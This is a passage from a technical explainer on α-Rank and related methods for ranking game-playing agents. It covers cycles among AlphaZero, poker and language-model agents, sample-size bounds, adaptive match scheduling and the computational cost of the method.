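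| 17 with trained neural networks | 508.9 | 508.1 (PUCT) | 53% |

The ratings can range from 0 to 1,000, but a gap of 5 points already reduces the penalty for a pair to under 1% of its maximum, so spreading them further lowers the penalty very little. The last column is easier to interpret. The new algorithms usually rank above PUCT, the search rule that AlphaZero uses, but the two are about level when both use trained neural networks. With 1,000 simulations per move instead of a time limit, the new algorithms rank above PUCT in 46% of the games with neural networks.

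Li and colleagues highlight one of the five new algorithms because it came first in all four sets of games under both limits. Because they chose it for this consistency, its record overstates what another run would be likely to produce. With 1,000 simulations, an algorithm from a different run came seventh on the 19 held-back games. The rankings also measure strength only within this pool. Against specialised programs at their easiest settings, the new algorithms scored at most 41% in Othello, 10% in Go on a small board and 7% in chess.

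Another weakness is the small number of games behind each payoff, because infinite-α scores depend on which side of 50% a win rate falls. In two-player games, each pair of algorithms played at least 100 games. If one algorithm truly wins 55% of its games against another and there are no draws, it will lose more than half of 100 games about 13% of the time. In four-player games, 16 algorithms can form 3,876 different line-ups, and the target was about 17,100 games, or between four and five per line-up. However, four-player games are only a small part of the collection, and errors in individual games partly cancel out over hundreds of ballots.

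Li and colleagues chose α-Rank because Elo can't represent cycles, and because in games with several players, a third player can decide who wins. Their main results don't include a ranking by average payoff, so they don't show whether using α-Rank made a difference. About 87% of the games have two players, and for these, average payoffs would also have produced a ballot. The ballots would differ mostly in games where the algorithms beat one another in cycles, or where an algorithm's average comes from large wins over weak opponents.

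## Do real agents form cycles often enough for the choice of method to matter?

When α is large, α-Rank gives an unbeaten agent a score of 1 and every other agent 0, as it did with the AlphaGo variants, whereas Elo ranks them all. At large α, α-Rank adds information beyond Elo only when the strongest agents beat one another in a cycle, as the leading soccer agents and AlphaZero snapshots did.

Cycles among weaker agents don't affect these scores, because the populations move on to stronger agents and never come back. So whether the best agents in the pool belong to a cycle matters more than how common cycles are in the game.

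### Narrow at the top, wide in the middle

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, argues that in many games, cycles occur mostly among strategies of middling strength. The paper pictures a game's strategies stacked by strength, with the best at the top. The width at each height represents how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The resulting shape resembles a spinning top. It is narrow at the top because near-perfect players have few ways to differ, narrow at the bottom because a player who loses to everyone cannot be part of a cycle, and wide in the middle because there are many ways to be about equally good. The researchers examined nine real games and found this shape in all of them.

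One way to measure the width is to compute the Nash equilibrium mixture of the agents, set aside the agents it uses, and repeat with the rest. Each group set aside is a Nash cluster. In the four-agent game, the first cluster is A, B and D, and the second is C alone. If there were no cycles or ties, every cluster would contain a single agent. *JiangJun* (2023), a paper about a program that plays Xiangqi (Chinese chess), applied this measure to more than 10,000 recorded games from an online platform. The clusters were largest at ratings between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a small sample for the purpose, since loops also arise by chance when players have played each other only a few times.

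Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a large class of games, including Go and StarCraft II, contains very long cycles. For example, a thousand numbered copies of a strong Go program could each open with moves that encode their number. Each copy could then recognise its opponent and resign according to a shared list, which could be written to produce any cycle. But people don't enter such programs in tournaments, so a proof that cycles exist shows little about how often trained agents form them.

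The training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, is more relevant. DeepMind kept a league of earlier versions as opponents and added agents whose job was to find weaknesses. An agent that only plays its latest version can learn to beat one strategy, forget how to beat an older one, and keep cycling through the same strategies. This is good evidence that cycles occur during training, but weaker evidence about finished agents, because the league was meant to produce agents without such weaknesses.

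If the spinning-top picture is right, most cycles occur among agents of middling skill, and a large-α ranking would give all of these agents 0 if the pool also contained much stronger players. But a pool may contain only middling players, such as language models that play chess far below the level of specialised programs. Its best agents are then in the wide part of the figure, where cycles are common.

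### Games without cycles where Elo still fails

The evidence in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* is narrower than its title, which implies that real games have no cycles. Bertrand and colleagues found that their two-number model predicts results from real games significantly better than Elo does, but the model can also represent some cycles, so better predictions alone don't establish that cycles are rare. The paper's claim is also compatible with the spinning-top picture, since a top can be tall and thin, with large differences in skill and only small cycles at each level.

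Their proof that Elo can misorder agents without any cycle matters more for choosing a method. Elo needs both a clear order and additivity, which means that the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The four-agent pool without D has a clear order but is not additive, so Elo and α-Rank with a large α pick different winners even though it has no cycles.

### Eight language models playing Werewolf

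Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for cycles in 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight language models. They counted each model on the winning team as beating each model on the losing team. For each pair of models, they then drew an arrow from the one with more wins to the other. The resulting graph had no cycles.

The researchers also drew random samples of games, with replacement, and counted the cycles in each. Samples of 1,000 games had 2.048 cycles on average, and samples as large as the full data set had 0.047. These cycles are all sampling noise, because the full data set contains none.

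Even a thousand games can produce false cycles because some of the models are very close in strength. Two werewolves face six other players, so a game yields at most twelve pairwise results, and 1,000 games yield at most about 430 for each of the 28 pairs of models. Gemini 3 Flash Preview has an Elo rating of 124 and GPT-5.2 has 122, which implies a win rate of 50.3% for Gemini. With 430 results, which of the two wins more often is close to random.

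When the gaps between agents are larger, false cycles disappear quickly with more games. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If each pair plays 11 games, the majorities form a cycle about 20% of the time, not far below the 25% expected from three equal agents. With 101 games per pair, they form a cycle 4% of the time, and with 1,001, less than one time in a million.

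In the full data, Elo and two voting methods ranked the eight models in the same order as the official game-theoretic rating, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first and GPT-5 mini last. The voting methods were Copeland's, which counts how many opponents an agent beats, and Ranked Pairs, which accepts the most lopsided majorities first and skips any that would create a cycle. On these pairwise results, α-Rank with one population and a large α would therefore give Gemini 3 Pro Preview a score of 1 and tie the other seven at 0. Elo is clearly more useful here because it also ranks those seven.

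Werewolf is a poor game for finding cycles. A model may be especially good at deceiving one opponent, but whether it wins also depends on the other six players. The record between two models therefore mostly reflects their average skill, and ranking models by an average can't produce a cycle.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ranked pairs of models as teammates, and the order was much less clear. A voting method that separates agents into levels placed the 28 possible pairs in only six levels. They report that 48% of the entries in their comparison table were zero. Of the 368 zeros, 336 were unavoidable because their rules don't allow comparisons between two pairs that share a model. With so many comparisons missing, pairs may share a level because of a lack of evidence rather than a cycle.

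The poker results almost certainly contain a cycle. GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but lost to the other seven models by wide margins. If any of those seven had a losing record against either Gemini model, the three models would form a cycle. If none did, Gemini 3 Flash Preview could have had a winning record only against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is unlikely because it made a profit over the whole tournament. But the cycle would not affect α-Rank's scores for large α, because GPT-5.2 won at least 57% of its matches against every opponent.

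### The Concordia contest

In the 2024 Concordia contest, language-model agents haggled over prices, organised strikes and negotiated alliances in text-based scenarios where cooperation was beneficial. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and the 25 teams wrote the code around it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) ranked the entries by five methods: Elo, Copeland, Ranked Pairs, maximal lotteries repeated to give a full ranking, and an experimental method. The experimental method treats each run of a match as a separate election instead of combining the runs first.

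In the first stage, agents played mostly alongside characters that the organisers had designed. The five agents with the highest Elo ratings and a baseline agent then played one another in a final. The table shows where these six finished.

| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Each run separately | Final, voting methods | Final, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (tie) | 2 (tie) | 4 | 6 |
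| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 (tie) | 4 (tie) | 5 | 4 |
| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2 (tie) | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 (tie) | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15 (tie) | 14 (tie) | 14 | 16 (tie) | 6 | 5 |

Before the final, the methods ranked the eventual winner, cgcal, anywhere from second to thirteenth. Three of Smith and colleagues' tables put it in the top five at this stage, although they write that it was never there. The methods disagreed partly because the agents were closely matched. The top six Elo ratings were within 30 points of one another, and only five agents did significantly better than the baseline.

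Some agents also formed cycles. In the maximal lotteries ranking, the whole-number part of a score is the agent's level and the fraction is its probability within that level. Megamind is alone on the top level with 18.00. Below it, super_agent, v2v_agent and cgcal share level 17, with scores of 17.43, 17.31 and 17.25. Three agents share a level in this way when they beat one another in a loop, and two more groups of three appear further down.

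The leader, megamind, is in none of these loops. Its Copeland score was 25, the maximum with 26 agents, so it beat every other agent. On these votes, α-Rank with one population and a large α would have given megamind the whole score and left cgcal with 0. (Ranked Pairs ties megamind with super_agent for first place, which shouldn't happen to an agent that beats every other, so the two tables may count the votes differently.) In the final, megamind beat only two of its five opponents. Its unbeaten record in one set of scenarios was a poor guide to how it would do against stronger opponents, and no ranking method could have corrected for that.

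The final itself had no cycles, since the Copeland scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is only possible when the agents have a perfect order. All four methods that Smith and colleagues applied to it agreed on the top three, but Elo put megamind last even though it had beaten both super_agent and the baseline. This is the kind of error that Bertrand and colleagues describe, here in a tournament between real agents. Heavy losses to stronger opponents can pull an agent's rating below those of agents it beats.

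### Cycles at the top

For each pool of agents, one can ask whether a single agent beats all the others, and whether there are cycles anywhere else:

| Pool | Agents | One agent unbeaten? | Cycles below the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo variants | 7 | Yes | None |
| AlphaZero snapshots | 56 | No, six agents share the top group | Unknown |
| Soccer agents | 10 | No, six agents share the top group | Unknown |
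| Language models at poker, by matches won | 10 | Yes, GPT-5.2 | Almost certainly |
| Language models at Werewolf | 8 | Yes, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | None |
| Concordia, first stage | 26 | Yes, megamind | At least three |
| Concordia, final | 6 | Yes, cgcal | None |

Five of the seven pools have an unbeaten agent, and α-Rank's large-α scores are of little use for them. The collection is small and uneven, and two of the pools come from the same contest. The two pools without an unbeaten agent come from the original α-Rank paper, whose authors had a reason to pick interesting examples. Still, the pools fit the spinning-top picture quite well, since in those with both a clear winner and a cycle, the cycle is lower in the ranking.

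### Why the Game Arena leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry

The largest recent comparison, the November 2026 Game Arena leaderboard, cannot settle the question because its method assumes there are no cycles. The leaderboard ranks 39 language models on ten games, from chess to a word-association game. Plomecka and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to 147,015 episodes, giving every game the same total weight.

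They had practical reasons for this choice. Chips won at poker and points won in a negotiation are on different scales, but both can be converted to a win, a draw or a loss. Playing every pair the full number of times in every game would also have cost about $2.4 million more. Models also come and go. Six left the competition in October 2026 before some of the newest arrived, so 293 of the 6,972 combinations of a pair and a game have no results. α-Rank needs an entry for every pair, but Bradley–Terry can compare two models that have never met by using their results against shared opponents.

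The same feature can hide a cycle. The match scheduler stops adding games between two models once the Bradley–Terry model identifies the stronger one with enough confidence. Pairs rated within 40 points of each other use about 96% of their allowance, and pairs at least 500 points apart use about 16%. If a highly rated model has a specific weakness against a much weaker one, the scheduler may stop after only a handful of their games, and the upset would barely affect the final ratings.

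Plomecka and colleagues' checks on the scheduler can't detect this. They simulated results with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the true strengths never form a cycle. They also replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament between 18 models. Using 24% of the games, it ordered 98.9% of pairs the same way as the full tournament, but both orders came from fitted ratings, not head-to-head results.

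Six other ways of combining the games ranked only 20 to 31 of the 741 pairs of models differently from the leaderboard, and five of them kept the same four models on top. This suggests that the choice of weights matters little, but all six methods average or pool results, and none allows for cycles. Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings assume that a single measure of strength can put all the models in order.

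That assumption is doubtful across such different games. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the leaderboard and ranks first in six of the nine games it has played, but it ranks last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, where Claude Fable 5.2, third overall, ranks first. The average rating gap between two models is 235 points within a single game but only 92 on the combined scale.

Specialisation of this kind can create cycles even without noise. Suppose three models rank X, Y, Z in one game, Y, Z, X in another, and Z, X, Y in a third. No single game has a cycle, but across the three, X beats Y in two games, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two. A single rating per model would show a three-way tie.

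### How the choice of agents hides cycles

The choice of agents limits, often unintentionally, how many cycles can form. The four-agent game has no cycle without D, and the AlphaGo programs formed one only after Tuyls and colleagues added Zen. A pool with one or two agents at each skill level will usually have a clear order, because each agent comfortably beats those below it. The leading models that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose from five laboratories have chess ratings from 0 to 1325, with large gaps between groups, so cycles are unlikely among them.

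Larger pools of similar agents have many more chances to form cycles. Eight agents form 56 groups of three, and 39 agents form 9,139. On the November leaderboard, eleven consecutive models, from GPT-6.1 Terra at 210.6 to GPT-5.2 at 176.8, are so close that the first should beat the last only 55% of the time. If language models do form cycles, they are likely to appear in this group, but this is also where an evaluator would need the most games to tell a real cycle from one produced by chance.

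## What does the ranking cost in games played and in computation?

Using α-Rank requires playing games to fill in the payoff table and then computing scores from the table. Playing the games usually takes longer. Rashid and colleagues estimate that a chess match between programs takes roughly 40 minutes. At that speed, playing 100 games for each of the 1,540 pairs among the 56 AlphaZero snapshots would take one machine almost twelve years.

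### One wrong arrow

With infinite α, the scores depend only on which way each arrow in the response graph points. An error in an estimated payoff does no harm until it changes which of two payoffs is higher, and then it can change every score. In the single-population version of the four-agent game, all three of A's match-ups are within five points of 50%. Reversing any one of them has these effects:

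| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True win rates | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A loses to B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A loses to C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A beats D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each pair plays 101 games, each of A's match-ups has about a 16% chance of coming out the wrong way, so the chance of at least one wrong arrow is about 40%. With 1,001 games per pair, the chance of at least one wrong arrow falls to about 0.2%. Match-ups that the stronger agent wins 90% of the time need far fewer games. After 11 games, the weaker agent has about a 0.03% chance of being ahead.

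Getting all of A's match-ups right 95% of the time takes about 450 games per pair. Elo ranks this pool B, A, C, D, and recovering that order requires A to win more games in total than C. A leads by only a tenth of a win per round robin, so 95% reliability also takes about 450 games per pair. An Elo error has a smaller effect, because it swaps A and C, whose ratings are only 18 points apart, whereas an α-Rank error can cut A's score from 0.4 to 0.

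### How many games guarantee the right arrows?

Rowland and colleagues worked out a number of games that is enough for any payoff table, with any number of players. Let |S| be the number of profiles and K the number of players, and let every payoff lie between −M and M. Let Δ be the smallest gap between two payoffs that the ranking compares, which are one player's payoffs from two agents against the same opponents. Every arrow is right with probability at least 1 − δ if each profile plays N games, where

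N > 8 M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / Δ².

If every estimated payoff is within Δ/2 of its true value, no comparison is reversed. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value, the chance of a larger error in one payoff is at most 2e^(−NΔ²/(8M²)). The table holds |S| × K payoffs, so the chance that at least one has a larger error is at most |S| × K times that. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for N gives the formula.

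Two players with four agents each have 16 profiles. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the smallest payoff gap is 0.1 (five percentage points in win rate), and the required confidence is 95%, the formula gives 5,724 games per profile, or about 92,000 in total. Halving the gap quadruples the number of games, while doubling the number of profiles adds only 554 games per profile.

The formula depends on Δ, which an evaluator rarely knows before playing the games. If two payoffs are exactly equal, Δ is zero and no number of games is enough. This happens in the two-population version of the four-agent game, where B and C each win 45% of their games against A and 90% against D.

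For finite α, Rowland and colleagues bound the error in the scores themselves, but the bound is far too loose to use. With the same 16 profiles, 50 members per population and α = 0.1, it would take about 10⁵⁸ games per profile to guarantee that every score is within 0.1 of its true value. In their simulations, around 1,000 games per profile gave reasonably accurate scores for soccer and poker agents, and the number needed rose with α.

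Their bound for Elo does not contain Δ. Close match-ups require no extra games because the guarantee covers the accuracy of the predicted win totals, not the order of the agents. For four agents, 4,615 games per pair are enough to estimate each agent's predicted total of wins to within 0.1, with 95% confidence.

### Playing until the intervals separate

Rowland and colleagues' algorithm, ResponseGraphUCB, doesn't need to know the gaps in advance. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The algorithm works as follows:

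1. List every pair of profiles that differ in one player's agent.
2. Choose a profile from a pair that is still on the list and play one game with it.
3. Update the profile's average payoffs and the confidence interval around each, which is a range that very probably contains the true payoff.
4. Cross off every pair whose two intervals no longer overlap, since it is now clear which payoff is higher.
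5. When the list is empty, compute the infinite-α ranking.

The intervals have to be wider than usual because the algorithm checks them after every game, and each check adds another chance of error. Rowland and colleagues prove that the arrows are all correct with the chosen probability. The algorithm needs close to the number of games given by the fixed formula, and it drops pairs with wide gaps early. In a small game with two players and two agents, it took 244 games. It took 20 when it used the fact that the players were interchangeable and that one player's win was the other's loss.

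Rowland and colleagues tested the algorithm on wins and losses drawn at random from known payoff tables, so they could count the wrong arrows. The first tests used randomly generated two-player games, called Bernoulli games, whose win rates were not too close to 50%. Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are designed for win-or-lose results, needed fewer games than Hoeffding intervals. Relaxed versions, which cross off a pair while its intervals still overlap slightly, needed about a tenth as many games. The guarantee no longer holds for them, but they still got reasonably few arrows wrong.

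Soccer was harder, with ten agents on each side making 100 profiles and 900 comparisons. Rowland and colleagues capped the experiment at 100,000 games, or 1,000 per profile, and every version without the relaxation used them all. Versions that settled one pair completely before moving to the next got more arrows wrong when they had to be more certain, because they used most of their games on a few close pairs and had none left for the others. An evaluator with a fixed number of games should therefore spread them more widely. Ranking the soccer agents with a single population would also help, since it has only 45 match-ups to settle.

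The poker game had three players with three agents each, which makes 27 profiles and 81 comparisons. Its rankings varied more from run to run than the soccer rankings did, although its payoff table was much smaller. Rowland and colleagues suspect this is because more of the poker game's payoff gaps are close to zero.

### From uncertain payoffs to a range of scores

An evaluator who runs out of games can still calculate how much the scores might change. If all three of A's match-ups in the four-agent game are undecided, each could go either way, so there are eight possible response graphs. B scores 1 in the four graphs where it beats A. In the other four, A scores 1, 0.4, 0.33 or 0.2, depending on how it does against C and D. Across the eight graphs, A's and B's scores could each range from 0 to 1, while C could score up to 0.33 and D up to 0.2.

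Checking every possible graph is practical only when a few arrows are undecided, since 30 undecided arrows allow more than a billion graphs. Rowland and colleagues avoid this by using the average time the process takes to return to a profile. A profile's share of time is one divided by that average, so a share of 0.4 means a return every 2.5 mutations on average, counting a mutation that leaves the profile unchanged as a return. The highest possible score therefore comes from the arrow directions that make the average return time shortest, and finding them is a kind of shortest-path problem.

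Each arrow connects two profiles, so a solver that chooses the best directions separately at each profile could have the same arrow pointing both ways. Requiring the choices to agree makes problems of this type hard in general, but Rowland and colleagues prove that, for α-Rank, dropping the requirement doesn't change the best achievable value. Standard methods can therefore find the range quickly. The range may be somewhat too wide, because the method allows some combinations of arrows that no payoff table within the confidence intervals could produce.

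### Playing only the games that matter

ResponseGraphUCB tries to determine the direction of every arrow, even those that cannot affect the ranking. Rashid and colleagues give an example with two good agents and two bad ones. The second good agent beats the first 55% of the time, both always beat the bad agents, and the bad agents split their games against each other evenly. The second good agent gets a score of 1, and the only uncertain match-up that affects the ranking is the one between the good agents. But ResponseGraphUCB also plays many games between the two bad agents, and it cannot determine which is better because they are exactly equal.

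Rashid and colleagues instead choose the match-up expected to reduce uncertainty about the ranking the most, a criterion called information gain. They start with a probability distribution for each payoff and update it as results come in. To estimate how likely each ranking is, they draw many payoff tables from these distributions and rank the agents in each one. For every match-up, the algorithm simulates possible results, updates the distributions as if each result had happened, and estimates how uncertain the ranking would still be on average.

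This saves games but takes much more computation. For a four-by-four table of agents, choosing one match-up takes 80,000 α-Rank calculations, because the method ranks 500 tables for each of ten imagined results in each of the 16 entries. The researchers reduced the computation by playing the chosen match-up many times before choosing again. They also found that a single imagined result barely changed the estimates, so their program counts each one 100 times. The extra computation is worthwhile when games are slow, as in the video game Dota 2, where a match can last two hours.

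A version that needs less computation measures how far an imagined result would shift probability from one ranking to another, counting a shift as larger when the rankings differ more. It did about as well as information gain.

With two good and two bad agents, the new methods concentrated on the decisive match-up but were hardly better overall than ResponseGraphUCB. They were clearly better with eight agents, including three good ones that formed a cycle, each beating the next 55% of the time. Building two facts into all the methods improved the new methods' results further: the two sides' win rates add up to 100%, and every good agent has the same win rate against every bad one. But these were artificial games, in which most match-ups were irrelevant by design. The mathematical guarantee for the ranking also covers only a version that plans all its games in advance, while the tested version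 chooses one match-up at a time.

### Filling in the table from a few entries

Similar agents tend to get similar results, so some entries in a payoff table can be predicted from others. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding, so a table with more repetition has a lower rank. In *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2021) play a random selection of match-ups, fill in the rest of the table by assuming that its rank is low, and run α-Rank on the completed table.

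For n agents and a table of rank r, a number of entries proportional to n × r × log n is provably enough. With 1,000 agents and rank 2, this product is about 14,000, compared with a million entries in the full table, but the theorem doesn't specify the constant that multiplies the product.

Many real tables don't have a low rank. In Du and colleagues' list, the table for 880 tic-tac-toe strategies has rank 880 and the table for 888 versions of AlphaStar has rank 888, the highest possible ranks. The table for 1,001 strategies in Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, has rank 50. The method can still work if a lower-rank table is close enough to the real one, and Du and colleagues approximated the AlphaStar table with rank 32. On a selection of real games with exact payoffs, they needed 60% to 80% fewer entries. For a pool of 888 agents, that reduction would still leave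 79,000 to 158,000 pairs to play.

Rowland and colleagues had tried something similar on the soccer table in 2019, and generally got the smallest ranking errors when they filled in the log-odds of winning. This is plausible because rating models produce low-rank log-odds tables. Elo's log-odds are differences between two ratings, so its table has rank at most 2, and the extra pair of numbers in mElo raises this limit to 4.

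Table completion could help when some agents have never met, as on the Game Arena leaderboard. But it is risky with infinite α, because estimating a true win rate of 49% as 51% reverses an arrow. The completed table is also unlikely to show an agent's unusual weakness against one opponent if that match-up is missing. Du and colleagues also give a guarantee for noisy payoffs, but it contains the same enormous factor as Rowland and colleagues' finite-α bound.

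### Elo as the method to beat

α-Rank learns about an arrow only from games with the two profiles it connects, whereas Elo uses each game to adjust ratings that affect every forecast. Lanctot and colleagues' 2026 study shows how far simple methods of this kind can go. In each round, an algorithm chose a task and two agents, received their scores and produced a new ranking. Elo made no attempt to choose informative match-ups and simply picked at random. In tests with eight agents and 50 tasks, it still found and ordered the top three without error within 10,000 rounds, or about 357 per pair of agents.

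Averaging the raw scores did even better on this artificial data, with an average error of 0.003 compared with 0.009 for Elo. On the Atari data, averaging was the worst method, with an error of 0.242 compared with 0.033 for Elo. Elo does not need scores from different games to be comparable, because it uses only which agent scored higher.

Choosing tasks carefully helped when the order of the agents varied more from task to task. A method that kept a small, representative set of tasks had an error of 0.037, compared with 0.050 for Elo. The study did not include α-Rank, so it doesn't show whether α-Rank would need more games on the same data. Its results do show that a sophisticated way of choosing games should have to beat random choice combined with Elo before an evaluator adopts it.

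### Counting profiles

The number of games and the amount of computation needed grow fastest with the number of player slots. The table shows this for games of different sizes. Its last column uses Rowland and colleagues' infinite-α formula with the same payoff range, smallest gap and confidence as the 16-profile example.

| Agents per slot | Slots | Profiles | Arrows to settle | Total games under the formula |
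|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 48 | 92,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 100 | 900 | 719,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 1,536 | 2.2 million |
| 16 | 4 | 65,536 | 2.0 million | 850 million |
| 20 | 6 | 64 million | 3.6 billion | 1.2 trillion |

If the slots are interchangeable, twenty agents in six slots form 177,100 line-ups instead of 64 million profiles, and the formula requires about 2.5 billion games. The ranking code accepts tables that list only the line-ups, according to OpenSpiel's *alpha rank* documentation. Researchers often play far fewer games than the formula requires. In the four-player games that Li and colleagues used to compare search algorithms, each line-up played four or five games, while the formula would require more than 10,000.

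A single population avoids this growth because it has one state per agent. The 888 AlphaStar versions need 888 states with one population and 788,544 with two.

### Solving for the shares

Once the payoffs are available, α-Rank computes the stationary distribution of a matrix with one row and one column per profile. For 20 agents in six slots, the matrix has 4.1 × 10¹⁵ entries and would take up about 33,000 terabytes. Almost all the entries are zero, because only one player can switch at a time. Each of the six players can switch to 19 other agents, and the profile can also stay the same, so each row has at most 6 × 19 + 1 = 115 nonzero entries. Storing only these takes about 59 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a large server.

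A general-purpose solver doesn't exploit the zeros in the transition matrix, and its running time grows with the cube of the number of profiles. For 256 profiles, it takes about 17 million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly. For 64 million profiles, it takes 2.6 × 10²³ steps, or more than eight years at a quadrillion steps per second. Doubling the number of agents per slot in a six-player game multiplies the number of profiles by 64 and the number of steps by 262,144.

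The power method is a simple alternative that uses the zeros. It starts with any set of shares and applies the transition probabilities repeatedly until the shares stop changing. In the example with 64 million profiles, each pass takes about 7.4 billion multiplications, which is manageable, but the number of passes depends on how often the populations move. In Battle of the Sexes with α = 0.1, populations stay at a matched profile for around 200,000 mutations on average. A calculation that starts with all the weight on that profile therefore needs hundreds of thousands of passes, and higher values of α require even more.

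For infinite α, a program can find the sink components with a standard graph search, which takes time proportional to the number of arrows, and then solve the equations only for the profiles inside them. For the AlphaGo variants, the only sink component is a single agent, so there are no equations to solve.

### Is α-Rank tractable?

Computer scientists usually call a method tractable if its running time is polynomial in the size of its input, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe α-Rank as scaling tractably in the number of agents, with a running time polynomial in the number of profiles. In *α^α-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) objected that the original paper never specified the input.

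If the input is a list of the agents available to each player, the running time is exponential in the number of players. For six players with 20 agents each, the list has 120 entries but leads to 64 million profiles, and every additional player multiplies that number by 20. Yang and colleagues conjecture that finding the top-ranked profile from such a list is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They reason that checking a proposed answer seems to require the whole calculation. This is weak support, because researchers usually prove NP-hardness by showing that a fast method for the problem would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

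Yang and colleagues raised the issue with α-Rank's inventors, who replied that the input is the payoff table. The claim is then correct, but Yang and colleagues say that it hides the work of building the table. They compare this to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Picking the shortest route is easy given a list of every possible route, but doing so would not count as solving the problem.

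The comparison with finding the best route is only partly fair. A short list of distances determines the length of every route, so an algorithm might find the best one without listing every route. With arbitrary agents, only the full table determines all the payoffs, so any method that depends on every payoff has to read the whole table. The contrast that Omidshafiei and colleagues draw with Nash equilibrium also holds, since no known method finds an equilibrium quickly in every game, even with two players and a complete table.

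Much of the disagreement over how well α-Rank scales comes from the word "agent". The α-Rank paper uses "agents" for the programs under evaluation and "players" for the slots they fill. For a fixed number of players, the number of profiles is polynomial in the number of agents. Yang and colleagues use "agents" for the players, and the method does not scale well with the number of players.

They also estimate the cost in dollars, but the figures are wrong. According to the paper, building the matrix for 20 players with eight strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars, even if the payoffs were free. Its formula gives 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. The graphics processor in the paper performs 5.6 trillion operations per second and rents for $0.90 an hour, so the job would take about 80,000 hours and cost about $72,000.

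The conclusion still holds for other reasons. There would be more than 10¹⁸ profiles, and storing the nonzero entries would take about 1.3 billion terabytes. Playing one game per profile at a tenth of a cent each would cost over a quadrillion dollars.

A second estimate of the cost of obtaining the payoffs for the seven Go agents is $207 million. It multiplies the computing behind one model by the number of agents, rather than the number of match-ups. The method also counts backward passes through a network, which happen only in training. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the cost of creating the agents, which would be the same for any ranking method.

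### Ranking without storing the matrix

Yang and colleagues' own method, also called α^α-Rank, avoids storing the matrix. For the correct shares, the flow into each profile equals the flow out of it, so the method searches for shares that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the two flows. It starts with equal shares, then repeatedly picks a profile at random, calculates the difference there and adjusts the shares to reduce it. Each step needs only one row of the transposed matrix, which the program builds at that point. Penalties keep the shares positive and their total close to 1.

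A second version, α^α-Oracle, also avoids considering every profile. It starts with a few strategies per player, ranks the profiles they form, and adds each player's best reply to the top profile. It repeats this until there are no new strategies to add, then restarts from other initial strategies. Yang and colleagues have no proof that this finds the correct top profile, and they say that in the worst case it takes about as much work as the original method.

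On random matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, α^α-Rank was about 1,000 times as fast as OpenSpiel's default implementation and used half the memory. The default is a slow baseline because it computes a full eigenvalue decomposition, while α-Rank needs only one set of shares. α^α-Rank also stopped at an approximate answer, and the comparison didn't measure how closely its scores agreed with the default's.

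A driving simulation with five cars and five driving styles per car had 3,125 profiles. The researchers knew in advance that the profile of five rational drivers should rank first. Both versions found it, using about 10,000 times fewer iterations than the power method.

The largest test used the Ising model, a physics model of magnetism, with 25 magnets in a five-by-five grid. Each magnet points up or down, which makes about 33 million profiles. On a single machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, α^α-Oracle found the same temperature-driven change from order to disorder as a standard simulation. A formula gives the payoffs, so the test didn't require playing any games. The model is also an easy case for a search based on best replies, because magnets gain by pointing the same way and always settle when they take turns switching to a better direction. Agents that beat one another in cycles would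 be a harder test.

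## Can the ranking be used to train agents as well as compare them?

Researchers can also use the scores to choose which opponents a new agent should practise against. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues tried this in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), published the same year as α-Rank. The approach did well in small poker games, but most later training methods choose opponents in other ways.

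### Training against a pool

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a method called Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO. Like AlphaStar's league, it keeps the earlier agents as opponents:

1. Start with one agent for each player, usually one that plays at random.
2. Play the match-ups that are missing from the payoff table.
3. Compute a distribution over the agents in the pool.
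4. For each player, train a new agent against opponents drawn from that distribution, and add it to the pool.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when training finds nothing new.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so the new agent can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The new agent is a best response if no other agent would earn more on average against the same opponents.

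The distribution chosen in step 3 determines what the pool learns. Equal weights on all earlier agents give fictitious play, which spends much of training on beating weak opponents. A Nash equilibrium of the pool gives an older method called double oracle. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with exact best responses, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium of the full game, because it stops only when neither player can gain by switching to any agent, inside or outside the pool.

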